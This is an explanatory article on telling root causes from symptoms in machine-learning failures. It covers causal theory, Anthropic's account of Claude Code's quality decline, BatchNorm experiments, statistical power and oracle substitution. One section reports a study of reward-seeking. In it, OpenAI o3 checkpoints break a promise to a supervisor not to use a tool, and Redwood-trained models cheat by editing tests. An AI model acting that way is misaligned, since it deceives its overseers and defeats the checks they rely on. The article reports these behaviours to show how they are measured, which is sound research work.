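# Telling root causes from symptoms in machine-learning failures

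## What makes something a root cause rather than a symptom

Root cause analysis traces a failure back to something whose correction would prevent it. Engineers use it on assembly lines, in cloud computing and in ordinary software, as well as on machine-learning systems, whose behaviour comes largely from training on data rather than from rules written by a programmer. When a machine-learning system fails, several things tend to look wrong at once. For example, a language model (a program trained to produce text piece by piece) may give a wrong answer and also repeat itself for half a page. The repetition may have caused the wrong answer, but if the two only occurred together, stopping the repetition will make the output tidier and leave the answer wrong.

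A *failure mode* is a recurring way a system goes wrong, described precisely enough that someone can measure its rate. "The model is bad at arithmetic" is too loose, but "the model's final number differs from the answer key" is precise enough to count. The method in *Counterfactual-based Root Cause Analysis for Dynamical Systems* (Weilbach, Gerwinn and colleagues, 2024) formally requires such a description. Before it can look for causes, it needs a function that sorts every recorded run into faulty or normal, such as the final inspection on an assembly line.

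A *symptom* accompanies or follows a failure, and removing it alone does not fix the failure. A *root cause* is the furthest upstream factor whose correction prevents the failure under stated conditions, counting only factors that are under consideration and can be changed. A *bottleneck* is the part of a system whose improvement would raise overall performance most if the other parts stayed the same. A document-search step can work as its builders intended and still be a bottleneck because it limits the steps after it.

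An *intervention* sets one variable to a chosen value from outside and lets the rest of the system respond. Engineers can intervene on a thousand fresh inputs and count the results. A *counterfactual* is what would have happened in the same case if one thing had been different. Nobody can observe a counterfactual directly, because the case has already happened, but re-running a program with one change can come close.

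### Four structures behind one correlation

Suppose the logs show that a warning sign, repetition, and a failure, wrong answers, occur together far more often than they would by chance. Repetition may cause wrong answers, for example by using up the space the model needed to work out the problem. Wrong answers may cause repetition, if a model that has gone off track doesn't reach a natural stopping point. A third factor, called a *common cause*, may produce both without either causing the other. Or each may lead to more of the other, as when a mistake leads to repetition and the repetition leads to further mistakes.

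All four can produce the same correlation in the logs. They differ in what happens when somebody intervenes.

| Structure | Suppress A | Correct F |
|---|---|---|
| A causes F | F becomes rarer | A stays as common |
| F causes A | F stays as common | A becomes rarer |
| A common cause produces both | F stays as common | A stays as common |
| A and F feed each other | F becomes rarer | A becomes rarer |

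Suppressing A shows whether A is worth fixing, but not how A and F are causally related. If F persists, A may be a consequence of F, or both may be effects of something else. Tracing what produces A helps find the origin of F only in the second case, because whatever produces A also produces F.

"Upstream" has no obvious meaning in a feedback loop, so Weilbach and colleagues unroll the loop over time. Each variable gets a separate copy for every time step, and arrows run only from earlier copies to later ones. A at step 3 can then affect F at step 4, which affects A at step 5, and the graph contains no cycle. For a failed run, they ask whether the failure would still have occurred if one subsystem had behaved normally at one particular moment. Unrolling the loop also helps explain why resetting A once may achieve little. If F is still present, it will regenerate A a step later, whereas suppressing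 A at every step breaks the loop.

### An invented example with numbers

Half of a model's inputs are long. Long inputs lead to repetition 80% of the time and to wrong answers 60% of the time. For short inputs, the rates are 20% and 10%. Among inputs of the same length, repetition and wrong answers are independent, and neither affects the other. The counts for 1,000 outputs are as follows.

| Inputs | Repetitive outputs | Wrong among these | Other outputs | Wrong among these |
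|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 long | 400 | 240 | 100 | 60 |
| 500 short | 100 | 10 | 400 | 40 |
| All 1,000 | 500 | 250 (50%) | 500 | 100 (20%) |

In the bottom row, repetitive outputs are wrong two and a half times as often as the others. Suppressing repetition still leaves 300 wrong answers among the long inputs and 50 among the short, so the overall error rate stays at 35% rather than falling to 20%, as the bottom row alone might suggest. Repetition predicts errors only because it is correlated with input length, with 80% of the repetitive outputs coming from long inputs, compared with 20% of the rest.

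The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced a notation that distinguishes the two quantities. The error rate among outputs that happened not to repeat is P(F | no A) = 0.20. The error rate after someone prevents repetition is P(F | do(no A)) = 0.35. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* illustrates the difference with a barometer. Falling air pressure both lowers the reading and brings the storm, so the reading predicts the storm, but moving the needle by hand does not change the weather.

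Comparing inputs of similar length would have revealed the problem here without any intervention, since long inputs have a 60% error rate with or without repetition. But this comparison is possible only if length was recorded, and it doesn't show whether length itself causes the errors. If it does, splitting every long input into short ones should reduce the error rate to 10%. If people write more when their questions are harder, difficulty may cause both the length and the errors, and splitting may not help.

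### Interventions and counterfactuals

The philosopher James Woodward built an account of causation on this contrast. Roughly, X causes Y if some intervention on X would change Y in the background circumstances of interest. This definition depends on what counts as an intervention, and the *Causation and Manipulability* entry lists four conditions. The intervention must fully determine X, so that X's former causes no longer affect it. It must not influence Y by a route that bypasses X. It must not result from anything that affects Y by such a route. And it must leave Y's other causes unchanged.

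These conditions are easy to break in practice. An engineer might stop repetition by truncating every long input. If length itself causes the errors, the error rate drops from 35% to 10%, and the engineer wrongly concludes that repetition was the cause. Another engineer might apply a repetition penalty only to short inputs, then compare outputs with and without it. The error rates would be 10% with the penalty and 60% without, even if the penalty had no effect, because input length determined which inputs got the penalty and also affected how often the answers were wrong.

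Critics call this account circular because an intervention is itself a cause. The entry concedes that the account cannot reduce causation to anything non-causal, but argues that one can check the four conditions without already knowing whether X causes Y, which is what an experiment requires.

Woodward's account suits claims about what a change would do in general. For a single failed case, the standard starting point is Lewis's *Causation* (1973), which says that an event e depends causally on an event c if e would not have occurred without c. To test this, we take the possible situations without c that are most like the actual one and check whether e is absent too. We hold the past fixed, so we cannot reason that if the barometer had not fallen, the pressure must have been normal and there would have been no storm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation*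 (2001) explains that Lewis excluded such "backtracking" so that two effects of a common cause would not count as causes of each other.

Lewis also allowed for chance by counting c as a cause of e if e would have been much less likely without c. This version applies to language models because they usually pick each piece of text partly at random, so one re-run that comes out right proves little.

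### Necessary causes, sufficient causes and backups

Removing a suspected cause tests whether it was necessary, but something can be a cause without being necessary. Dyrkolbotn (2017), in *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality*, illustrates this with a poisoning. If Jane and Julie each give Bob half a lethal dose, his death behaves like the output of an AND gate, which switches on only when all its inputs are on. Both half doses are necessary, so removing either one saves him. If each woman gives him a full lethal dose, his death behaves like the output of an OR gate, which needs only one input. Either dose is enough to kill him, so neither is necessary and removing one does not save him.

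A removal test would therefore misclassify each of two full doses as a symptom. Removing both together reveals the mistake, and so does adding the suspected cause to a healthy case. A single full dose kills a healthy Bob, whereas forcing the model in the invented example to repeat itself would produce no extra wrong answers. Adding can also miss a cause, since a single half dose does no visible harm. If a suspected cause makes no difference either when removed or when added, it is a much better candidate for a symptom than if only one test had been run, though both tests can miss a half dose given alongside a full one.

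Formal theories of causation give different answers in the mixed case, where Jane gives half a dose and Julie gives a whole one. Dyrkolbotn reports that Jane is a cause under the two earliest definitions by Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl, but not under Halpern's most recent one. Dyrkolbotn prefers to say that she contributed. Someone who wants to prevent the death doesn't need to settle the question, because removing Julie's dose is enough and removing Jane's is not.

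A *backup cause* is a second factor sufficient for the same effect, so the effect remains when the first is removed. It may be inactive until then. The counterfactual entry describes two assassins aiming at a dictator. One fires, and the other, who would have fired if she hadn't, sees her pull the trigger and holds back. Her shot killed the dictator, but he would have died without it. Lewis explained why her shot still counts as the cause by tracing a chain of dependence. The death depended on the bullet in flight, which depended on her taking aim, and no such chain connects the other assassin to the death. Neural networks can also contain backups, so a component may have been contributing to a failure even if removing it changes nothing.

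### From defect to visible failure

A failure often surfaces a long way from its origin. *Causes and Effects in Computer Programs* (Zeller, 2003) describes how this happens in conventional software. A programmer leaves a defect in the code, and some input makes the program execute it. The resulting error in the program's state, which Zeller calls an infection, spreads from one state to the next until it becomes visible as a failure. Every failure traces back to an infection and every infection to a defect, but not every defect causes a failure. A defect may never run, or may run harmlessly, and a later step may mask or correct an infected state before anyone notices.

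Searching along this path is hard because a run passes through millions of states or more, and each can be large. Zeller shows one state of the GNU C compiler with 42,991 variables and 44,290 references between them. Comparing a failing run with a working one turns up many differences, which Zeller calls anomalies and treats only as starting points. To show that an anomaly is a cause, he says, the investigator has to change it and see the failure disappear. Electricity would also pass this test, since the program would not have failed without it, so he adds that the cause to look for is a minimal difference between the actual run and the closest one that works.

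Zeller also distinguishes causes from errors. Something is a cause if changing it removes the failure, which experiments can establish. An error is a deviation from what is correct, and without a formal specification someone has to judge what is correct. This distinction matters more for trained networks than for compilers. In a network, a batch of mislabelled training examples can be the defect and a distorted internal value the infection, but no specification defines a correct internal value.

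### A two-part test

Nagalapatti, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Root Cause Diagnosis using In-Distribution Interventions*, combine the search for anomalies with the demand for a fix. They work on cloud services, where the measured quantities are things like the response time of each component, and a causal graph records which quantities directly affect which. To qualify as the root cause of an anomaly at some target, a quantity has to meet two conditions:

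- It is anomalous while its direct causes are not.
- Had it taken its usual value, the target would not have been anomalous.

One of their illustrations has three possible root causes of a problem in a quantity X5: X1, X2 and X4. All three are anomalous. X2 fails the first condition because its anomaly came from X1, which feeds into it. X4 meets the first condition because its anomaly arose independently, but it fails the second. X5 equals X2 plus only a hundredth of X4, so restoring X4 barely changes X5. This leaves X1 as the root cause.

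The method applies the fix inside a statistical model fitted to past data, nearly all of it from normal operation, rather than to the live service. An example shows how an interventional estimate of the fix's effect differs from a counterfactual one. Suppose the true relationship is Y = 2X + noise and the model has learned Y = 2.2X + noise, which is close enough at the usual value, X = 1. One day X = 10 and Y = 21, so the true noise was 1, and with X at 1 that day's Y would have been 3. A counterfactual estimate uses the model to infer the day's noise as 21 − 22 = −1, then predicts Y = 2.2 − 1 = 1.2. An interventional estimate does not use the day's noise. It draws a fresh value from the usual range around zero and predicts Y near 2.2. The counterfactual estimate is for exactly the right quantity, but it relies on the model at X = 10, where the model is least accurate. Nagalapatti and colleagues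 prove more generally that, for simple chains of variables, the error of the interventional estimate depends on how much the noise usually varies and does not grow with how extreme the anomaly is.

On PetShop, a benchmark of response-time faults in a cloud application, their method's recall on the first guess was 0.90, 0.90 and 1.00 for the three kinds of fault. Ranking components by their correlation with the target scored 0.40, 0.70 and 0.50. Much of that gain comes from the first condition, since an older method that only looks for anomalous components with normal causes reached 0.80, 0.90 and 1.00. The fix condition helped more in simulated systems where the researchers had planted irrelevant anomalies. With a single root cause, non-linear relationships and additive noise, their method scored 1.00 on the first guess and the older one 0.00, though the older one always had the true cause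 among its first three guesses. When the noise acted inside the non-linear relationships instead, their method fell to 0.60 on the first guess and the older one stayed at 0.00, while both had the true cause among their first three guesses in 80% of runs. Planting irrelevant anomalies favours a method designed to reject them, but real logs also contain many such anomalies.

The first condition has two limits. If two root causes lie on the same path, the upstream one makes the downstream one's direct causes look abnormal, so the test may wrongly discard the downstream one. The method therefore assumes at most one root cause per path. The second limit, which matters more for machine learning, is that the condition misses causes that are not anomalous. In the invented example, half of all inputs are long, so length is not anomalous, yet shortening inputs might remove most of the errors. The first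 condition suits incidents, where a system that normally works has stopped working. A model that has always failed on a certain kind of input has no earlier period of working correctly to compare with, so the case for a root cause has to rest on the fix condition.

### The objection that there is no root cause

Some people who study accidents reject the idea of a root cause. Cook, a physician concerned with patient safety, argues in *How Complex Systems Fail* that complex systems have so many layers of defence that no single fault can bring them down. An accident requires several small faults at once, each of them necessary but sufficient only together. Cook concludes that naming a root cause is "fundamentally wrong" and reflects a social need to blame something specific. *Each necessary, but only jointly sufficient*, a post on the Kitchen Soap blog, agrees and attributes the search for single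 causes to the reductionism of modern science and engineering.

Cook describes an AND gate. If each contributor was necessary, correcting any one of them would have prevented the accident. That leaves several candidates for the root cause, so his description doesn't support his conclusion that there is none. Choosing among them requires a further principle. Lewis had already noticed that people single out "the" cause because it is abnormal, under human control, or simply what they want to talk about. The definition of a root cause given earlier makes that choice explicit, because it defines "root" relative to the variables under consideration and the changes available.

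Two teams can therefore name different root causes for the same failure and both be right. A team that controls only what users may submit will name input length as the root cause and split the long inputs. A team that can also change the training data may trace the failure further back and find that the model saw very few long examples. Zeller similarly remarks that where "the" error lies depends on whom you ask. In his example, a function in someone else's library misbehaves, its owners refuse to change it, and the programmer works around it.

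Cook's practical warning still holds despite this reply. The mixture of small faults in a complex system keeps changing, so the same accident was unlikely to recur anyway, and fixing the last step that led to it adds complexity while preventing little. This is a serious worry after a one-off disaster in a system with many defences, but it applies less to a failure mode with a steady rate of 35%, because the same conditions return every day and a fix can prevent the same failure each time.

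## Turning a suspected cause into a test that can fail

To name a root cause is to predict that correcting one factor will stop the failure or make it rarer. The prediction is worth testing only if some result would count against it, and most of the work needed to ensure this comes before anyone changes the system. An investigator first defines the failure, measures its rate, reproduces it, and checks whether it is one failure or several. They then list rival causes and look for a change whose result would differ depending on which cause is responsible. They write down the result they expect under each cause before running the experiment with controls.

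### Defining and reproducing the failure

A definition of the failure has to specify the inputs, the settings and the rule for counting an output as a failure. For the repetitive model in the invented example, the definition might be that the final number differs from the answer key in 35% of outputs on these 1,000 questions, with this version of the model and these instructions. The counting rule needs to be checked as carefully as the model. If the marking program also rejects answers over a length limit, suppressing repetition will lower the measured error rate even though the model reaches the right number no more often than before.

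Reproducing a language model's failure means getting the same failure rate, not necessarily the same bad output. A question that the model gets wrong in three runs out of ten is a reproducible failure. The reproduction also has to match the conditions in which the failure occurred, and it is easy to get those wrong without noticing. Engineers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had this problem in spring 2026.

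### One failure or several

In March and April 2026, users complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three separate changes.

| Change | In force | Models affected | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Claude Code seemed less intelligent |
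| Bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Forgetfulness, repetition, odd choices of tools |
| Instruction to write less | 16 to 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 | Worse code |

Anthropic lowered the default effort setting on purpose. At high effort, Opus 4.6 sometimes worked for so long that the interface seemed frozen, and in internal tests medium effort saved a lot of time and reduced intelligence only slightly. Many users disliked the change. Anthropic made the setting more visible, but most people kept the default, so it reversed the decision.

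Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation, so the model has a record of why it made its previous edits. Anthropic meant to delete old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour, because the stored copy that makes follow-up requests cheaper would have expired by then anyway. The reasoning bug instead deleted old reasoning at every turn for the rest of the session, so the model continued with less and less record of what it had been doing. Anthropic believes the bug also made usage limits run out too fast, a complaint that had seemed separate, because the shortened requests no longer matched the stored copy.

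Staff could not reproduce the bug at first because two unrelated experiments interfered. One ran only on internal servers and involved message queuing. The other changed how Claude Code displayed reasoning and happened to suppress the bug in most command-line sessions, so even tests of the public version did not show it. The faulty code had already passed human review, automated review and several kinds of automated test. Finding and confirming the cause took over a week. A clean test is evidence against a user's complaint only if the test system matches the user's in every respect that affects the bug, and staff did not yet know which respects those were. Anthropic has since promised that more of its staff will use the exact public version.

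The instruction to write less was in the system prompt, the standing text a product places before the user's messages. It told the model to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final replies to 100 unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no loss of quality. During the investigation, engineers ran *ablations*, removing single lines of the prompt to see what changed, and used a broader set of evaluations than before. One of these showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction.

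Anthropic adds that the instruction caused harm in combination with other prompt changes. Removing one line at a time can find such a contributor, but it would miss two lines that each caused the same harm on their own, like the two lethal doses in the poisoning example.

The complaints had more than one cause, although together they looked like one broad, inconsistent decline. If they had shared a cause, they would have had the same start date and come from the same set of users. The breakdown shows that whatever went wrong with Opus 4.7 cannot have come from the effort setting or the reasoning bug, and that the bug affected only sessions that had sat idle for an hour. Anthropic also confirmed early on that its API, through which outside software calls the same models directly, was unaffected. This suggested that the problem was in the product built around the models rather than the models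 themselves.

Splitting the failure rate by date, model, product and type of session takes little work, and it should come before any test of a fix. Suppose an engineer had assumed the decline was a single failure caused by the effort setting. Restoring that setting on 7 April left the bug running for three more days, and many users would have kept complaining during that time. The engineer might then have ruled out the effort setting, although it was a real cause for some of those users.

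The account comes from the company whose product had failed, and apart from the 3% it gives no figure for how much each change contributed. The release dates and affected models are more certain, and they are enough to show that one decline had several causes. Anthropic had already described another set of overlapping faults in September 2025.

### Finding a change on which the rivals disagree

Once there is a single failure to explain, the list of possible explanations should include a common cause, the reverse direction and a fault in the measurement, as well as the investigator's favourite. A test is useful to the extent that these predict different results. In the invented example, long inputs fail more often, and either their length or their difficulty might be responsible. Collecting more long inputs will not help, because both explanations predict that they will fail. Padding easy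 short questions with irrelevant text is more informative. If length causes the errors, the error rate on those questions should rise from 10% towards 60%, and if difficulty causes them, it should stay near 10%. (Irrelevant text might also distract the model, so a rise would need a follow-up.)

Explanations of what a model is aiming at are harder to tell apart. In reinforcement learning, a grader, often an automated program, scores a model's outputs, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. This might produce a model that does what its developers intended, or one that does whatever it expects the grader to reward. The two act identically as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a collaboration between Apollo Research and OpenAI, introduces a test that distinguishes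 them. It defines *reward-seeking* as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends causally on its beliefs about what the grader prefers.

The obvious test is to change the model's belief and see whether its behaviour changes too. Some tests of motive do this by editing the prompt, but a capable model may disbelieve an odd claim there or recognise it as a test. Højmark and colleagues instead trained the model further on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts that treat the claim as true. The documents describe only what the grader rewards and never show a model acting on it, because the model could imitate such examples.

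Suppose the documents teach the model that the grader rewards list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in Python, over for-loops, a longer way to do the same thing. If the model then writes more comprehensions, it may be trying to please the grader. It may also have inferred from the grader's rewards that users want comprehensions. A companion post, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), adds that the training may simply have made comprehensions more salient to the model.

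The researchers trained several models, each to please one known authority, but instilling a single belief failed to reveal which one. One model was built to please OpenAI's leadership. After further training on documents in which EU law preferred comprehensions, it reasoned that the leadership must endorse EU law, and wrote comprehensions.

In the contrastive version, one copy of the model learns that the grader favors comprehensions and users prefer loops, and a second copy learns the reverse. The measure is the rate of comprehensions in the first copy's code minus the rate in the second's.

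| Explanation | One belief: grader wants comprehensions | Grader wants comprehensions, users want loops | Grader wants loops, users want comprehensions | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model tries to please the grader | More comprehensions | More comprehensions | More loops | Positive |
| The model tries to serve users | More comprehensions | More loops | More comprehensions | Negative |
| The documents bring comprehensions to the fore | More comprehensions | Same rate as the other copy | Same rate as the other copy | Near zero |

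All three explanations predict the same result for the single belief, and each predicts a different gap for the opposed pair.

Højmark and colleagues applied the design to checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 model, which are copies saved at different stages of training. The checkpoints came from a run that trained for capabilities, without safety training. In one task, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but then cannot finish the job without it. A late checkpoint broke the promise in 87% of runs when the documents taught that the grader rewards finishing and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and in 9% when they taught that the grader rewards honesty and the leadership wants the job finished. For an early checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training.

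The early checkpoint also shows why the two copies should be compared with each other. Both sets of documents lowered its rate of broken promises well below the original level. The researchers suspect this happened because both sets often mentioned honesty and promises. Comparing either copy with the untouched model would have mixed that effect with the effect of the belief about the grader.

Several controls support this reading. In coding-style tests with no grader involved, the researchers also set users, leadership and a fictional EU regulation against one another. The gaps between these authorities changed comparatively little during training, so it is unlikely that later checkpoints had merely become more responsive to authorities in general. The method also gave sensible results on two models that Redwood Research, a separate organisation, had trained on coding tasks until they learned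 to cheat by editing the tests. On short Python tasks, the average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 points before that training to 86 after it for one model. For the other, which Redwood reported had learned to cheat less strongly, it rose from 2 points to 15.

On the models built to please a known authority, the method identified all three targets on short Python tasks. On three other sets of tasks, it showed the model built to please users leaning slightly towards the grader. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to the model itself, which had learned its role least well and started from a base that already favoured the grader. Their explanation is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the result.

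A gap near zero is harder to interpret than a large one. The researchers had to rework the documents and the training recipe many times to get reliable results, so a gap near zero on a new model could mean either that the model doesn't seek reward or that it never adopted the beliefs. The evidence about o3 also comes from a single training run.

### Writing the prediction down

Each explanation in the table above rules out some of the possible gaps, but many explanations of neural networks are compatible with any result. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, argue that research into how networks work has relied too heavily on intuition and attractive pictures, and they show how to strengthen a vague claim in stages. Their example concerns neurons, the small units that make up a network. Some are "feature-selective", meaning they respond mainly to one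 thing, such as curves in an image.

The weakest version of the hypothesis is that "feature-selective neurons are the foundation" of how networks function. No result could count against it, because nobody has specified what it would mean for it to be false. A slightly better version is that if selectivity matters, selective neurons should exist. That prediction could fail, but finding such neurons would show little, because they might exist without mattering and the prediction doesn't include how many would appear by chance.

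The next version specifies an experiment and its expected result: removing selective neurons will lower the network's accuracy. In the strongest version, removing neurons selective for curves should lower accuracy on round objects in proportion to how selective the neurons are. This version also includes a rival hypothesis, that the network represents curves as a pattern spread across many neurons. If so, removing the pattern should lower accuracy more than removing the single neurons.

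The same steps work for the repetitive model. "Repetition is at the heart of the errors" is too vague to rule anything out. "Repetitive outputs are wrong more often" is true but misleading. "Suppressing repetition will lower the error rate" is a prediction that can fail, and in the example it does. Adding how far the rate will fall, and on which inputs, would make the claim stronger. For example, it could be that the rate will drop from 35% to 20%, with the whole drop among inputs that used to produce repetition. If input length is responsible instead, the rate will stay at 35%.

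Both experiments in Leavitt and Morcos's strongest version remove something, and removal tests necessity. The version therefore doesn't quite separate what is necessary from what is sufficient, although they claim it does. They make a similar point elsewhere in the paper. Removing a neuron from a finished network shows how well the network works without a part that was there throughout its training, but not whether the network needed to develop such neurons in the first place. To find out, they had trained networks in a separate study with a penalty on neurons that respond selectively to one class of images. The networks largely managed without such neurons, and some performed better.

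A written prediction also limits the choices an investigator can make after seeing the data. Leavitt and Morcos borrow the term "researcher degrees of freedom" for choices such as which data to exclude and which conditions to compare. Each choice left open gives the investigator another chance to find the result they hoped for, so the prediction should specify the measure, the number of runs, the exclusions and the smallest effect that would count. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) sets similar requirements for claims about faults inside a network: a stable unit to intervene on, predictable effects and clear criteria for success or failure. It argues that current methods for finding causes inside networks often don't meet them.

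### Removing the cause and inducing it

As the poisoning example showed, removing a suspected cause and inducing it in a healthy case can lead to different conclusions. Together, the two tests have four main outcomes.

| Removing it where present | Inducing it where absent | What the pair supports |
|---|---|---|
| Failure becomes rarer | Failure becomes more common | It is a cause, and it needs no partner found only in the original cases |
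| Failure becomes rarer | No change | It contributes, but only together with something that the healthy cases lack |
| No change | Failure becomes more common | It can cause the failure, but a backup cause keeps the failure going in the original cases |
| No change | No change | It is probably a symptom |

Removing the suspected cause can also make the failure more common. If suppressing repetition raised the error rate, the repeated text was probably helping, for example by giving the model a second attempt at the problem.

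The table applies only if each change did what the investigator intended and nothing else. "No change" means little until someone has checked the outputs and confirmed that the repetition went away. An induced cause may also be stronger than the natural one. If a model makes errors when forced to repeat a sentence 200 times, that is weak evidence that its usual three repetitions cause errors.

An induction test overturned the standard explanation of why *batch normalisation*, or BatchNorm, a widely used technique, speeds up the training of neural networks. A deep network is a stack of layers, each of which takes the previous layer's outputs, called activations, as its inputs. BatchNorm rescales the activations so that each has a mean of zero and a variance of one across a batch of training examples. The network then learns a new scale and offset for them. Ioffe and Szegedy (2015) introduced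 the technique in *Batch Normalization* and matched the accuracy of a leading image classifier with 7% of the training steps. They attributed the gain to a reduction in *internal covariate shift*, the change in later layers' inputs as training adjusts the earlier layers, which forces the later layers to keep readapting.

According to this explanation, BatchNorm improves training by reducing the shift. Comparing networks with and without BatchNorm can show that training improves, but not that the smaller shift is the reason. In *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?* (2018), Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues tested the reason by putting the shift back. They trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, and added random noise to the activations right after each BatchNorm layer. The distribution of the noise changed at every training step, so the later layers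 received less stable inputs than in a network without BatchNorm. If stable inputs explained the benefit, it should have disappeared. But the noisy network trained almost as well as one with ordinary BatchNorm, and much better than one without BatchNorm.

Santurkar and colleagues also added the same amount of noise to a network without BatchNorm, which then failed to train at all. This control rules out the objection that the noise was too weak to matter. Unstable inputs can evidently ruin training in a plain network, so the experiment shows only that BatchNorm's advantage doesn't depend on removing them, not that they are harmless.

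A defender of the original explanation could argue that the mean and variance of the inputs are the wrong measure of shift, so Santurkar and colleagues also measured how much an update to the earlier layers changes the gradient of a later one, meaning the direction in which training would adjust that layer. Networks with BatchNorm had similar or larger shifts by this measure, even though they trained better. *Understanding Batch Normalization* (2018) objects, in line with Leavitt and Morcos's argument, that internal covariate shift was defined so vaguely that it was hard to falsify.

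Researchers still haven't settled what should replace the old explanation. Santurkar and colleagues proposed that BatchNorm smooths the loss (the quantity that training tries to reduce), so that it changes less abruptly as training adjusts the network, which makes larger steps safe. *Exponential convergence rates for Batch Normalization* (2018) accepted their evidence against the shift explanation but emphasised a different benefit, that BatchNorm lets training adjust the length and direction of a layer's weights separately.

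*Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021) complicates the smoothing account. When every training step used all the data, the loss surface grew sharper until it roughly reached the limit for stable training at that step size, with or without BatchNorm. In one BatchNorm network, a measure of sharpness rose from 6.3 to more than 2,200 when the researchers followed training in very fine steps.

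*Stable Coresets via Posterior Sampling* (2025) described a full theoretical understanding of BatchNorm's stabilising effect as still an open question. Among teaching texts, *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) still presents BatchNorm as a way to resolve internal covariate shift. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) treats the shift and smoothing explanations as complementary, and smoothing as the easier one to test directly.

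### Controls and the number of runs

A *control condition* is a comparison run with no change, or with a change that should have no effect. The unchanged runs should take place alongside the changed ones. Last month's failure rate is a poor substitute, because a product like Claude Code may have changed several times since. Almost any edit to a prompt can alter a model's outputs a little, so an engineer who removes a suspected line should also try removing a line of similar length that nobody suspects.

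Leavitt and Morcos describe a case in which this kind of control was decisive. Saliency maps highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most to a network's decision. When Adebayo and colleagues replaced networks' trained values with random ones, many saliency methods still produced nearly identical maps. An edge detector, a simple program with no access to the network, often produced similar pictures. The maps had looked convincing because edges also stand out to people.

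Even with good controls, two sets of runs will differ somewhat by chance. Suppose a failure occurs in 30% of runs, and a team expects a fix to reduce this to 20%. By convention, the team accepts a 5% risk of finding a difference when there is none. It also wants an 80% chance of detecting the fall if the fall is real, which statisticians call 80% power. The number of runs needed in each arm, one with the fix and one without, is approximately

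n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.30 × 0.70 + 0.20 × 0.80) / (0.30 − 0.20)² ≈ 290.

The standard error of a difference measures how much it typically varies by chance. The observed difference must reach 1.96 standard errors to pass the 5% test, and the 0.84 is the extra margin that gives 80% power. With 290 runs per arm, the standard error is about 3.6 percentage points, so the observed fall has to exceed 7 points. If the true fall is 10 points, this will happen about four times in five. With only 50 runs per arm, the observed fall would have to exceed about 17 points, which would happen only about one time in five with the same fix, so a team that saw no significant effect would have learned very little.

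Smaller effects take many more runs to detect. Detecting a fall from 30% to 25% takes about 1,250 runs per arm. If the 3% drop in the Claude Code case means three percentage points, detecting it from a starting success rate of, say, 70% would take about 3,800 per arm. This may partly explain why weeks of testing missed the drop, although in its account Anthropic stresses that the later evaluations were broader and doesn't mention whether they were larger.

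The formula also assumes that the runs are independent. Running ten questions 29 times each produces 290 outputs, but the result may depend heavily on which ten questions the team picked. A better test uses 290 different questions and runs each one both with and without the fix. Comparing the two results for each question usually reduces the number of runs needed.

Testing many suspected causes produces false alarms. If an engineer removes 20 lines from a prompt one at a time and tests each removal at the 5% level, one line on average will appear to matter even if none has any effect. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. So any line that stands out needs a second test on fresh runs before anyone calls it a cause.

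## Finding the bottleneck by replacing one part with a perfect one

Many machine-learning systems consist of several components in a row, each working on the output of the one before. When the final output is wrong, any of them may be responsible, and a team that picks one to improve could spend months on it and change nothing. *Oracle substitution* estimates beforehand how much an improvement could be worth. An investigator replaces one component's output with the correct answer, as if an oracle had supplied it, and measures how much better the whole system does:

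1. Run the unchanged system on a set of inputs and record its success rate.
2. Choose a component and feed the next one the correct output in its place, leaving everything else alone.
3. Measure the success rate of the whole system on the same inputs.
4. Put the original component back, and repeat for each of the others and then for combinations.

Replacing a component with a perfect one shows how much the system would gain from improving it, and the component with the largest gain is the bottleneck. An ablation instead shows how much the system loses without a component, which can be a lot even when the component is already as good as it needs to be. Finding out why the bottleneck fails requires the removal and induction tests described above. Researchers also apply substitution to a single step of one run and to the activations inside a network, but this section covers replacing whole components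 and measuring the success rate over many runs.

### A pipeline with three stages

Suppose a system answers questions from a company's documents in three stages: search, reading and writing. The search stage finds the right document 70% of the time. Given the right document, the reading stage picks out the right fact 60% of the time. Given the right fact, the writing stage states it correctly 90% of the time. If the stages fail independently and a good answer needs all three, the system succeeds in 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.9 = 37.8% of runs.

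| Perfect stages | Success of the whole | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.8% | – |
| Search | 54.0% | 16.2 |
| Reading | 63.0% | 25.2 |
| Writing | 42.0% | 4.2 |
| Search and reading | 90.0% | 52.2 |
| Search and writing | 60.0% | 22.2 |
| Reading and writing | 70.0% | 32.2 |
| All three | 100% | 62.2 |

Reading is the bottleneck. The three single gains add up to 45.6 points, the share of runs that fail at exactly one stage, while making every stage perfect gains 62.2. The other 16.6 points come from runs that fail at more than one stage, which replacing one stage can't fix. In 10.8% of runs, for example, search and reading both fail while writing would have worked (0.3 × 0.4 × 0.9). Perfect search finds the right document in those runs, but the reading stage still misses the fact.

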